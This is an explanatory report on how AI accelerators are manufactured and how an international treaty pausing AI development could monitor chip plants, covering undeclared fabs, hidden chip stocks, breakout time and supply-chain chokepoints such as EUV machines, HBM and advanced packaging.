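# Governing AI chip factories: declared plants, undeclared plants and accelerators made outside any control

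## How an AI accelerator is made

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the large matrix calculations that train and run AI models. Nvidia's H100 is a familiar example. Factories called fabs build the chips on thin discs of silicon (wafers), and a smaller set of plants makes the memory and joins the parts together.

Governments that agreed to pause or limit AI development would have to deal with both the accelerators already in data centres and the new ones that chip plants keep producing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would monitor chip production and halt it wherever monitoring proves impossible. The obvious way to evade such a treaty is to build a secret factory. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements,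 nobody could build one for the most advanced AI chips today, because it would have to be too complex and too large. Judging that claim requires some knowledge of how the chips are made.

### From design file to server

Production starts with a design file, a layer-by-layer drawing of every transistor and wire. Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm produce these files but own no chip factories, so they hire a foundry, a company that manufactures chips under contract, such as the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). A mask maker then turns the drawing into photomasks, plates that each carry the pattern for one layer. ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print chips, compares the printing process, lithography, to projection. Light passes through the mask, and the optics shrink the pattern and focus it on the wafer. The machine then shifts the wafer slightly and prints the next copy.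 The largest pattern a machine can print in one shot covers about 858 square millimetres, and the processor in Nvidia's H100 is close to that limit at 814.

A wafer begins as a bar of very pure silicon, which a supplier slices and polishes. Inside the fab, one machine deposits a thin film on the wafer and another coats the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive layer. Lithography weakens the resist in the pattern of the mask. Etching then removes the film wherever the resist is gone. Finally, the fab implants impurities in chosen spots to change how the silicon conducts, which is called doping. This cycle repeats hundreds of times, first to build the transistors and then the metal wiring that connects them, according to *How are microchips made?*, an introduction by the Belgian research institute imec. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, and each must line up with the others to within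 nanometres. ASML's *How microchips are made* puts the manufacturing process at up to four months.

Probes then test each die (one rectangular chip) on the finished wafer and record which ones work. A diamond saw cuts the dies apart.

A working processor die needs much more work to become an accelerator. It calculates so fast that it would sit idle most of the time if it had to fetch data from ordinary memory across a circuit board. Almost every leading accelerator therefore has high-bandwidth memory (HBM) right beside the processor. Memory manufacturers make HBM in their own fabs. They produce memory dies, thin them, stack eight or more and run electrical connections vertically through the stack. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM. According to TechSpot, Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 generation, has two processor dies and eight HBM stacks in each package.

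Advanced packaging joins these pieces. For most chips, packaging is little more than a protective case with electrical contacts. For an accelerator, the packager sets the processor dies and memory stacks side by side on a base with extremely fine wiring, then mounts the whole on a substrate that connects to the circuit board. TSMC calls its version chip-on-wafer-on-substrate, or CoWoS. By May 2025, TSMC had been severely short of CoWoS capacity for two years, Taipei Times (2025) reported. When TSMC's plant in Arizona produced its first wafer of Nvidia's Blackwell processors in late 2025, the chips still had to go to Taiwan to be finished, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and TSMC produce the first Blackwell wafer made in the U.S*.

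Assembly firms put the packages on boards and add power supplies, cooling and network links. NVIDIA typically delivers its data-centre products as whole racks, subsystems or modules; one Blackwell design connects 72 accelerators and 36 general-purpose processors. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would track the hardware from the making of memory and processor dies through testing and packaging to final assembly.

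### Process nodes and the two kinds of lithography

Chipmakers sort manufacturing technology into generations, called process nodes, with names like 7 nm and 5 nm. The number once matched a length on the chip, but a 5 nm chip today need not have any part that measures 5 nanometres. Newer nodes fit more transistors into each square millimetre and use less energy per operation. Most AI chips in late 2025 were made on versions of TSMC's 5 nm node.

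How fine a pattern a machine can print depends mainly on its light. The Rayleigh criterion gives the limit:

smallest feature = k₁ × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and k₁ is a factor for the rest of the process that cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nm. The best are immersion machines, which raise NA to 1.35 by placing a film of purified water between lens and wafer. Their limit is about 36 nm. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nm, and the standard model has an NA of 0.33, which gives a limit of about 10 nm. In practice fabs stay somewhat above both limits.

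That shorter wavelength is very hard to produce. *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire, 2025), testimony to the US Congress on export controls, describes a laser that fires 50,000 times a second at falling droplets of molten tin, turning them into a plasma that emits the light. An EUV machine has over 100,000 parts and takes three Boeing 747s to ship. DUV machines still pattern most layers of every modern chip, and EUV is used only for the finest ones.

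The tightest wiring in a 7 nm-class chip has lines about 20 nm wide, too narrow for a DUV machine to print in one exposure. A fab without EUV can still make them by printing repeatedly. In the simplest form, it splits the dense pattern into two or more sparser ones, each with its own mask, and prints and etches them in turn so that each new set of lines falls in the gaps left by the earlier ones. TSMC made its first 7 nm chips with DUV alone, and SMIC, China's leading foundry, makes its own 7 nm-class chips that way.

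Every additional pass takes machine time and has to land within a few nanometres of the last one. In *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* (Lee, 2026), the analyst Samirul Ariff Othman expects more alignment errors, more defects and lower yields than with EUV. If each extra pass ruined 1% of the dies, twenty extra passes would ruin about 18%. Such losses hurt a company that has to compete on price, but they would matter much less to a government that wanted the chips badly enough.

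### Yield and wafer starts

Yield is the share of dies on a wafer that work. Larger dies have lower yields because each one is more likely to contain a defect. A textbook model puts yield at e^(−A×D), where A is the area of the die in square centimetres and D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre. With D at 0.1, a phone chip of one square centimetre yields about 90% and a die the size of the H100's about 44%. With D at 0.3, the phone chip's yield falls to 74% and the large die's to 9%. Real accelerators have higher yields than the model predicts, because designers include spare circuits and switch off faulty ones, but the effect of die size explains why a fab that makes phone chips with good yields can still have poor yields on AI chips.

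The usual measure of a fab's capacity is wafer starts per month, the number of wafers it begins to process. TSMC sorts its plants by monthly capacity into "mini" (about 10,000 wafers), "mega" (about 25,000) and "giga" (over 100,000). Its Arizona fabs appear to be "mega" fabs, according to AnandTech's *TSMC to Receive $6.6B Under US CHIPS Act*. Roughly 60 dies the size of the H100's fit on a standard 300 mm wafer. At a yield of 50%, even 1,000 wafer starts a month would give about 30,000 working processor dies a month, though someone would still have to supply the memory and packaging for them. TSMC says its total capacity in 2025, across all nodes and products, exceeded 17 million wafers.

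### What an ordinary fab looks like

Three sources give a good picture of a commercial plant. Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works* describes a typical Intel fab. Semiconductor Digest reports Exyte's figures for a large new fab; Exyte is a construction firm that has worked on close to 300 fabs. NIST, a US government agency, prepared the *Draft Environmental Assessment for TSMC Arizona* (2024) before the government subsidised three TSMC fabs outside Phoenix.

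| Feature | Figure | Plant |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | About $10 billion | Typical fab (Intel) |
| Total cost | Over $20 billion | Large new fab (Semiconductor Digest) |
| Cleanroom | 40,000 m² | Large new fab |
| Production tools | 1,200 | Typical fab |
| Production tools | 2,000 | Large new fab |
| Construction time | 20 months in Taiwan, 34 in Europe, 38 in the US | Large new fab |
| Site | 1,129 acres (457 hectares) | TSMC Arizona, all three fabs (NIST) |
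| Operating staff | 3,250 | TSMC Arizona, all three fabs |
| Electricity | 2.85 gigawatt-hours a day | TSMC Arizona, each fab |
| Water from the city | 4.755 million gallons (18 million litres) a day | TSMC Arizona, first fab |

McGuire puts tools at 70–80% of a chip plant's capital cost. The building accounts for the rest, and close to two-thirds of its cost is for services such as air handling, exhaust and ultra-pure water, according to Quartz (2026). These services protect the cleanroom, because a speck of dust can ruin a chip. The strictest grade of cleanroom allows at most ten particles of 100 to 200 nm in a cubic metre of air, whereas a clean modern hospital has about 10,000 dust particles in the same volume. In Intel's design the cleanroom takes up one of the building's four levels, and the other three hold the fans, pumps, pipes and electrical gear that support it.

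The electricity figure equals a steady draw of about 119 megawatts, comparable to that of a large data centre. NVIDIA specifies 100 megawatts for a data centre with 40,000 Rubin accelerators. Staff numbers are less certain. In a later summary of the Arizona project, NIST expects over 6,000 direct manufacturing jobs, nearly twice the figure in the draft assessment.

Some sites are much bigger than the fabs in the table. TSMC's Fab 18 in Tainan, the model for Arizona, covers 42 hectares and has more than 160,000 square metres of cleanroom in its first three phases, according to CDRinfo. Evertiq reported that TSMC planned for those phases to make over a million wafers a year and create 4,000 jobs. But all of these plants have to earn a profit, and large plants make chips more cheaply. TSMC lists high operating cost as the drawback of its "mini" class. The figures therefore describe a normal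 fab and are little guide to the smallest plant that could make accelerators at a loss.

### Counting computing power

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. Training runs are measured in total FLOP, and chip speed in FLOP per second. Scher and colleagues define one H100-equivalent as 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which is what an H100 can perform. A Rubin accelerator is about four H100-equivalents. The unit leaves out memory, which also limits what a chip can do, because the draft treats speed as more important.

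Total FLOP is the number of chips multiplied by the full speed of each, the share of that speed they reach, and the running time. DeepSeek-V3, a language model developed in China, took about 3×10²⁴ FLOP to train. A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents running at half their full 16-bit speed would take about 70 days to do that much computation.

### Declared, undeclared and ungoverned production

No treaty on AI chips is in force, so the examples here are hypothetical. "Covered chips" are those to which an agreement would apply.

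A plant is declared if its state has reported the plant's location, capacity and products under the agreement, as the United States might report TSMC's fabs in Arizona. An undeclared plant is one that can make covered chips or their key parts but that its state has not reported. The most obvious example would be a secret fab, but a packaging hall missing from a member's list would also count.

Undeclared output is covered chips that a known plant makes but its operator omits from its reports or declares as something else, for instance accelerator wafers recorded as phone processors. This is conceivable because the two products share some infrastructure, as If Anyone Builds It's *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* acknowledges. The finished chips are easy to tell apart, however, because an accelerator has large amounts of HBM and circuits specialised for multiplying matrices.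 The fab inspections in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) would check a plant's claimed capacity and look for unauthorised production.

Ungoverned production is the widest of these terms and covers all accelerators made outside monitoring. It includes undeclared plants, undeclared output, and publicly known plants in states that never joined. SMIC South, which houses China's largest 7 nm production line, would be one such plant if China stayed out.

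## Why a pause would depend on controlling new chips

The argument for controlling chip plants during a pause has four premises:

1. Dangerous AI development needs many specialised chips.
2. Governments can find and monitor most of the chips that already exist.
3. New chips made outside monitoring would undo that work.
4. Governments can control production.

Whether governments can control production depends on the structure of the industry. The other premises are mostly about how many chips a forbidden project would need, how many already exist, and how fast a plant could make more.

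### How many chips a forbidden project would need

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the computing power used to train the most notable AI models has grown about 4.1-fold a year since 2010, mainly because developers built bigger machines. The leading machines have more than 100,000 AI chips, cost billions of dollars and use as much power as a medium-sized city. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power in AI, estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP). It extrapolated the trend and expected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. A developer needs about 25,000 H100-equivalents, running at half their full 16-bit speed, to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in three months.

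Leading developers may use far more computing power than a dangerous system needs. Nobody knows how much training would produce one. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), therefore set the limits in their draft treaty of November 2025 well below the frontier. They would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller ones would need no permission. They would also ban using more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further. They added this ban because 50 to 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and nobody can recall the published ones.

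The draft also requires owners to register any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. A cluster of that size, running at half its peak 16-bit speed, would take about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate two years because they assume 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast.

Other proposals are more permissive. *How to Catch a GPU* lists four that specify a limit on training, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. A secret project would need a thousand times as much computation to exceed the loosest limit as the strictest, so how small a plant governments need to worry about depends heavily on which limit they choose.

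### How much of the existing stock governments could find

Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million were in operation. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at that point, according to its ownership data.

*How to Catch a GPU* uses Epoch AI's data to show how much public records reveal about who owns AI chips and where they are. Of 20.2 million chips (apparently counted in H100-equivalents), Epoch AI could link 15.7 million to the company that owned them. About 1.1 million of the rest were in China, and 3.4 million belonged to smaller or unknown owners. Epoch AI's public catalogue of data centres, which gives locations but covers only large facilities, accounts for 15% of the chips. Satellites can reliably identify a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents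 by its cooling equipment, but 100 fit into a 12-metre container that looks unremarkable from above.

Governments could do better than outside researchers because they can demand sales records and send inspectors. Scher and colleagues expect governments to be monitoring every cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day of an agreement, and every cluster above 1,000 by the tenth day. They allow two years for clusters of between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents.

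*AI 2040: Plan A*, released by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, gives the most specific estimate of what would remain hidden. The group, which also wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, describes a course it would like governments to take. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to jointly control the supply of new chips, locate all existing ones, and move them to data centres that each side can audit. This arrangement lets them delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040.

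A supplement on covert projects estimates, with 80% confidence, that China could hide 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power at the start of the deal without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and runs the operation well, and that American countermeasures are competent. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by a contributor to the scenario, puts the share that the two governments could track down at 98.5%.

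Chip smuggling gives some reason to doubt that the remainder would be so small. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, in breach of American export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's AI computing power and over 3% of the world's. Many of these chips are probably in ordinary commercial data centres that Beijing could find and declare if it wanted to, but American sales records would be little help to anyone checking the declaration.

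The two estimates are closer than they look. The scenario assumes a world stock of about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, and 660,000 would be 0.3% of that. The premise that governments can find most existing chips therefore looks sound in percentage terms. But 1.4% of 200 million is still 2.8 million H100-equivalents, more than enough to break every proposed training limit.

### Stock and flow

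The stock of AI chips is all the chips that exist at a given time, and the flow is what plants add each month. The flow is much larger relative to the stock for AI chips than in most industries, such as housing or shipbuilding. Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, about 65.5% of the total for the five main suppliers, according to Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. The total was therefore about 4.5 million, more than a fifth of everything sold up to then.

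Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total computing power of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, about 70% of the stock is always less than a year old. The computing power sold each quarter has grown more slowly, by about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Josh You also reported in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Google's accelerators alone added 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. Extending the sales trend from the end of 2025 gives a world stock of about 50 million H100-equivalents in December 2026, while extending the growth of the stock itself gives about 66 million.

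If production continued at this pace, an agreement that covered every existing chip but not the plants would apply to less than half of the world's AI computing power within a year. Scher and colleagues argue that governments should still track old chips, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. Some people disagree because new chips will soon far outnumber old ones. Likewise, a secret plant could supply a forbidden project even if it added a negligible fraction to the world's stock of chips.

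### What 1,000 wafers a month would produce

A plant that starts 1,000 wafers a month is very small by commercial standards. Its 12,000 wafers a year would be about 0.07% of TSMC's total capacity in 2025. Two hypothetical plants of this size illustrate what one could contribute. The first has a 5 nm-class process and makes a processor like the H100's. The second has a 7 nm-class process and has to join two processor dies to get the equivalent of somewhat less than one H100.

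The yields and the speed of the 7 nm-class accelerator are assumptions. For a die the size of the H100's, a yield of 20% corresponds to 0.2 fatal defects per square centimetre in the textbook model. A speed of 0.8 H100-equivalents is consistent with testimony by David Feith of the Hudson Institute that Huawei's latest chip in 2026, the Ascend 950PR, was still behind the H100 of 2022. Each H100-equivalent performs 5×10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about half its full 16-bit speed, so 10,000 of them reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 2.3 days.

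| | 5 nm-class plant | 7 nm-class plant |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer starts per month | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Candidate dies per 300 mm wafer | 60 | 60 |
| Yield | 50% | 20% |
| Working dies per month | 30,000 | 12,000 |
| Dies per accelerator | 1 | 2 |
| H100-equivalents per accelerator | 1 | 0.8 |
| H100-equivalents per month | 30,000 | 4,800 |
| Time to 10²⁴ FLOP with one month's output | 19 hours | 4.8 days |
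| Time to 10²⁶ FLOP with one month's output | 77 days | 16 months |
| Time to 10²⁶ FLOP with one year's output | 6 days | 40 days |
| One year's output as a share of a 50-million stock | 0.7% | 0.1% |

Even the worse plant could break MIRI's training limit within a week, using one month's output of chips. After a year, it would have enough chips to train a model on the scale of the largest models of early 2025 in about 40 days. Neither plant would noticeably change the world total.

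The result is not very sensitive to the assumptions. If the yield of the 7 nm-class plant were 5%, its monthly output would fall to 1,200 H100-equivalents, which would still reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under three weeks. Process quality matters much more at a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP. A year's output from the 5 nm-class plant would reach that limit in about two months, compared with 13 months for a year's output from the 7 nm-class plant at its original yield.

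The calculation covers only the processor dies. At 80 gigabytes per accelerator, the 5 nm-class plant would also need 2.4 million gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory a month, along with packaging for 30,000 accelerators. The figures are therefore an upper limit on what one small fab could contribute. They support the premise that unmonitored production would undo the monitoring of existing chips, but only if the memory and packaging are also available.

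### Why a plant is a longer-lasting risk than a shipment

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues restricts sales of chipmaking equipment more tightly than sales of chips. Members could normally sell accelerators to one another if the treaty's technical body tracked them. Selling equipment for making accelerators would require the agreement of every member of the executive council, which initially means both the United States and China. Scher and colleagues draw this distinction because an accelerator typically lasts only a few years, whereas a plant can keep making new ones for much longer. They worry particularly about a country that joins, builds up its own supply chain under the treaty's protection and then withdraws.

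A shipment of 30,000 accelerators shrinks as they fail, whereas a plant that makes 30,000 a month, each lasting four years, eventually sustains a stock of 1.44 million. For the 7 nm-class plant, the stock is equivalent to about 230,000 H100s.

Plants also affect breakout time, the time a state needs to build forbidden AI once it decides to. Suppose a project begins with a stock of S unmonitored H100-equivalents and receives r more each month. If it puts each one to work on arrival, its total computation after t months is:

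total FLOP = f × (S × t + ½ × r × t²)

Here f is the useful work one H100-equivalent does in a month, about 1.3×10²¹ FLOP. The factor of one half is there because chips that arrive during the period run, on average, for only half of it. With no initial stock, chips from the 5 nm-class plant in the example would reach 10²⁶ FLOP a little over two months after the first delivery, and chips from the 7 nm-class plant would reach it in under six months.

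A state that already had a suitable plant, a chip design and the other parts would have to add up to four months to process the wafers. A state without a plant would first have to build one. Commercial builders, who can buy the tools, take 20 to 38 months to build a large new fab. An existing plant can therefore cut years from breakout time, even if it is idle or makes phone chips and contains no forbidden chips.

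By the same formula, ten times the capacity shortens the time from first delivery to a given total by a factor of about three, because output accumulates. A country allowed to make a few accelerators in a plant built for many could raise its output quickly after withdrawing, which is why the draft lets the executive council cap production.

Scher and colleagues also considered having governments dismantle the existing chips and the supply chain behind them. A country that wanted to break out might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against this because they expect monitoring to work and want people to keep the benefits of existing AI. Under monitoring, however, a country could break out much sooner, and success depends on other states reacting within months.

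### Better algorithms and scattered computers

The computation needed for a dangerous system is falling, though all of these figures treat it as fixed. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a given level of ability drops threefold a year. If the trend continued for five years, a system that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 4×10²¹, and 16 H100-equivalents could train it in six days. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, alone cut the requirement by a factor of about seven. If the requirement keeps falling, control of chip plants would delay dangerous systems by some years but gradually stop working.

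MIRI's draft treaty would also ban or supervise research on more efficient training methods and better AI chips. MIRI thinks that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the prohibited research. Others doubt that a treaty could hold back ideas so easily. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's release post, one person predicted that researchers would discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware, and called for limits on what they may share. Another replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computation. If that were right, a shortage of chips would also slow algorithmic progress. A figure from a comment thread is weak evidence, but the disagreement matters because someone who expects efficient algorithms to come from small experiments has much less reason to care about controlling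 fabs.

Better algorithms would eventually make consumer hardware dangerous too. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would then fail. They think governments might be unable to monitor home computers and would be wrong to try. The treaty has a partial safeguard against states outside it, since members could not send them advanced chips of any kind without authorisation, including chips not meant for AI. For the hundreds of millions of machines inside member states, the only defence is to keep the computation needed for dangerous AI from falling that far.

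Distributed training is a more immediate problem. A cheater could spread thousands of accelerators over many small sites, each below the limit of 16 H100-equivalents, and connect them over the internet. The original draft prohibited this, but MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) concedes that inspectors who found one such site would have had trouble proving that it belonged to a larger network.

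The author reviewed published experiments and built a simulator to estimate how well a network of small sites would train a model at scales nobody has yet tried. MIRI then changed its definition of a covered cluster. A site now counts if its accelerators have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s, even if they are slow. This stops cheaters from filling a small site with slow chips that have a lot of memory. According to the simulator, the change nearly doubles the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and requires five times as many sites. Technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of them, and any technician could report the operation.

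Spreading chips across many small sites makes them easier to hide but does not reduce the number a project needs. Each month's output from the 5 nm-class plant would fill 1,875 sites of 16 accelerators. A fab cannot be split across thousands of small sites, so the objection applies much more to finding existing clusters than to controlling plants.

### Hidden stock compared with hidden production

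A government that wanted to cheat might never need a secret plant, because it could set aside chips before the agreement began. *How to Catch a GPU* argues that as the computation needed for a violation falls, hidden clusters would become impossible to find before secret fabs became practical. Even now, the paper cannot rule out a deliberately concealed cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

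The numbers bear this out. Applied to a stock of 50 million, the range in Plan A gives 50,000 to 700,000 hidden H100-equivalents. The smaller amount could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 46 days. In the breakout formula, new production contributes more than the initial stock only after 2S/r months:

| Hidden stock at the start | 5 nm-class plant overtakes it after | 7 nm-class plant overtakes it after |
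|---|---|---|
| 50,000 H100-equivalents | 3 months | 21 months |
| 700,000 H100-equivalents | 4 years | 24 years |

A small plant with an older process would add very little to a large hidden stock of chips during any likely pause. The output of a plant with ten times the capacity would exceed that stock in about two and a half years.

The counterargument is that controlling production keeps the problem from growing. If no chips leave the plants undetected, inspectors have a fixed number to find, and those chips gradually fail. But if a plant keeps supplying the project, inspectors must keep looking for new ones. This is a good reason to focus on production during a pause of a decade or more, but a much weaker one if the pause lasts two or three years. In a pause that short, a government with limited inspectors and spies would probably do better to send them after hidden clusters.

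Astral Codex Ten also reports the scenario team's calculation that a project with the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage. The team reasons that AI research takes many experiments, so a project with a small fraction of the world's chips progresses slowly. MIRI's treaty sets a stricter standard, under which a single large training run would count as a failure. Which standard is right depends on how close existing models are to being dangerous, because if they are very close, one hidden run could produce a dangerous model.

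### Capacity that remains if the deal collapses

Plan A lets the number of AI chips grow. Its largest cap on AI computing power is 100 billion H100-equivalents, about 2,000 times the present stock, according to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the scenario. The researcher Tom Davidson calls the additional computing power "dry tinder". As long as the rules held, companies could not use it for the research that leads to superintelligence. If the rules broke down, they could redirect it to that research at once, and the world would have far more computing power for a race than when the deal began.

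There is a serious possibility that the deal would collapse. Astral Codex Ten cites New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, which was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026. The critique adds that Plan A gives Washington and Beijing no way to settle disputes except bargaining and threats, although each could cripple the other's data centres. One of the scenario's authors replied that even a deal with so little structure would be better than the present situation.

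The AI Futures Project's scenario gets its progress from more chips and holds back new algorithms because ideas, unlike chips, leak to covert projects. This keeps the permitted projects far ahead of any hidden ones. A variant that participants in the discussion call Plan A* does the reverse, letting algorithms improve while tightly restricting the supply of chips. Its proponent thinks it could gain 15 to 30 years on its own in many circumstances.

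Restricting the supply would answer Davidson's objection, but it would also make every hidden chip more valuable. A covert project with 100,000 accelerators would hardly matter in a world with billions of them, but it might have one of the largest clusters on Earth if governments had dismantled the supply chain. A treaty that kept chips scarce would leave fewer to misuse if it collapsed, but while it lasted it would need much better detection of hidden clusters and secret plants.

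## The production steps that only a few firms can perform

A few companies control the supply of AI accelerators, and many people see this as the main reason governments could regulate it. Sastry and colleagues (2024) gave an early and influential version of this argument in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and share, whereas AI hardware is a physical product with an "extremely concentrated supply chain". Concentration was only part of their case, as they added that governments can detect computing power, measure it and deny it to particular users. *How to Catch a GPU* relies more heavily on concentration, arguing that so few firms make the essential parts that governments could track every new accelerator or, in the worst case, halt production.

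A chokepoint is a production step that few suppliers can perform, that has no ready substitute and that takes years to copy. A step with few suppliers may not meet the other two conditions. Before Russia invaded in 2022, Ukraine purified about half of the neon that chipmakers used in their lasers. Prices soared after the invasion, but chipmakers drew on stocks, recycled the gas and found other suppliers. For a treaty, it also matters how easily outsiders can observe the step.

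### EUV machines and their optics

ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines, and the German firm Zeiss is the only one that makes their optics. Glass absorbs extreme ultraviolet light, so the machine has to direct it with mirrors in a vacuum, which Zeiss polishes until they are smooth to well under a nanometre. ASML shipped its first prototypes in 2006, but chipmakers did not begin mass production with EUV until around 2019. Its Japanese rivals, Nikon and Canon, gave up on EUV. A newcomer would probably need more than a decade, even knowing that the method works.

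The machines are easy to count because ASML sold 44 in 2024 and its own engineers install and service them. ASML also cannot quickly make many more. Gore-Langton (2026) reported in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* that the company had planned to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028. ASML now expects its planned capacity to fall short of demand in both years, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026).

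EUV lithography is the easiest of these steps to replace. A fab can make 7 nm-class processors with DUV machines instead. Nikon sells these machines as well as ASML, and thousands are already in fabs around the world.

### Leading-edge logic

Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has between 85% and 95% of the world's capacity to make logic chips, which perform calculations rather than store data, at 5 nm and below. It also estimates that in the last quarter of 2025 TSMC shipped about 400,000 wafers at 3 nm and 576,000 at 5 nm, including 4 nm versions. Samsung and Intel are the only other firms with a comparable process in mass production.

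TSMC's lead is smaller in the foundry market as a whole, which includes older chips. Its share was 72.5% in the second quarter, according to figures from the market researcher TrendForce reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9% in the same quarter and China's SMIC 5.4%, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026).

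A leading-edge fab is easy to detect, but its output is harder to observe. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, the four largest American designers of AI chips, used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Most of the rest became phone, PC and networking chips. An inspector who only counted wafers would therefore learn little about how many accelerators a plant makes, and would have to find out which chips were on them.

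### High-bandwidth memory

Three companies make nearly all HBM. Counterpoint Research estimated that SK Hynix had 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and the American firm Micron 18% (Jie, 2026, *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix*). SK Hynix told investors that rivals could not replicate its advantages "in a short period of time", but Samsung's share had risen by 12 percentage points in one quarter.

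Samsung may since have taken the lead. The investment bank Bernstein estimates third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK Hynix, according to 권 (2026), *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, in the Korean outlet iNews24. The growth rates in the same report imply that the two were almost level in the second quarter. That is hard to reconcile with Counterpoint's 50% and 33%, so outsiders evidently do not know the shares very precisely. But in both estimates the same three firms are competing, and no fourth firm has come close to them.

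Bernstein's method helps show how observable HBM is, because its analysts worked from South Korean export statistics for the provinces where each company finishes its memory. HBM also has few uses outside AI. Epoch AI estimates that the four American designers took over 90% of the world's supply by value in 2025, so a large order from anyone else would stand out.

The production lines are less distinctive, because HBM is made from DRAM, the ordinary working memory in phones and computers, and a manufacturer can switch capacity between HBM and ordinary DRAM. SK Hynix did so in 2026, according to TrendForce, when signal timing problems delayed customers' approval of HBM4, the newest generation of HBM. The same three firms had 87% of all DRAM revenue in the third quarter, according to figures in 박 (2026), *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*. Smaller Taiwanese makers such as Nanya are growing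 quickly in older types of DRAM, but to make HBM they would still have to learn to stack the dies and connect them.

The substitutes for HBM are poor. Designers can use slower graphics memory or put all the memory on the processor itself. The American company Groq put all the memory on the processor in its first chip, which GlobalFoundries made on a 14 nm process and which needed neither HBM nor CoWoS. The chip ran language models very fast, but Groq had to link hundreds of chips to hold one large model and did not offer them for training.

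### Advanced packaging

TSMC does nearly all the advanced packaging for leading accelerators, and *How to Catch a GPU* finds no alternative of comparable scale or yield. Yields on CoWoS, TSMC's advanced packaging technology, exceed 98% (Chen, 2026, *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands*), which gives a sense of what a rival would have to match. A failed package is expensive because it can ruin the processor and all the memory attached to it.

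Packaging is nonetheless much quicker to expand than chipmaking. According to Epoch AI, CoWoS capacity grew nearly fivefold in two years, from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, reported delivery times for the equipment of at least seven to nine months. TSMC already had the expertise, so a newcomer would take longer, but several firms are trying to add capacity. Intel has a competing method, EMIB, and outside packaging companies are expanding too, according to Wang (2026), in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*.

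Outsiders also know little about CoWoS capacity, which TSMC does not publish. Epoch AI expected 90,000–110,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), a summary of a Taiwanese news report, puts the figure at 130,000. The gap is at least 20,000 wafers a month, though some of it may be real growth since Epoch AI made its estimate. The small 5 nm-class plant in the earlier example would need only one or two thousand wafers a month to package its 30,000 accelerators.

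### Other tools, materials and design software

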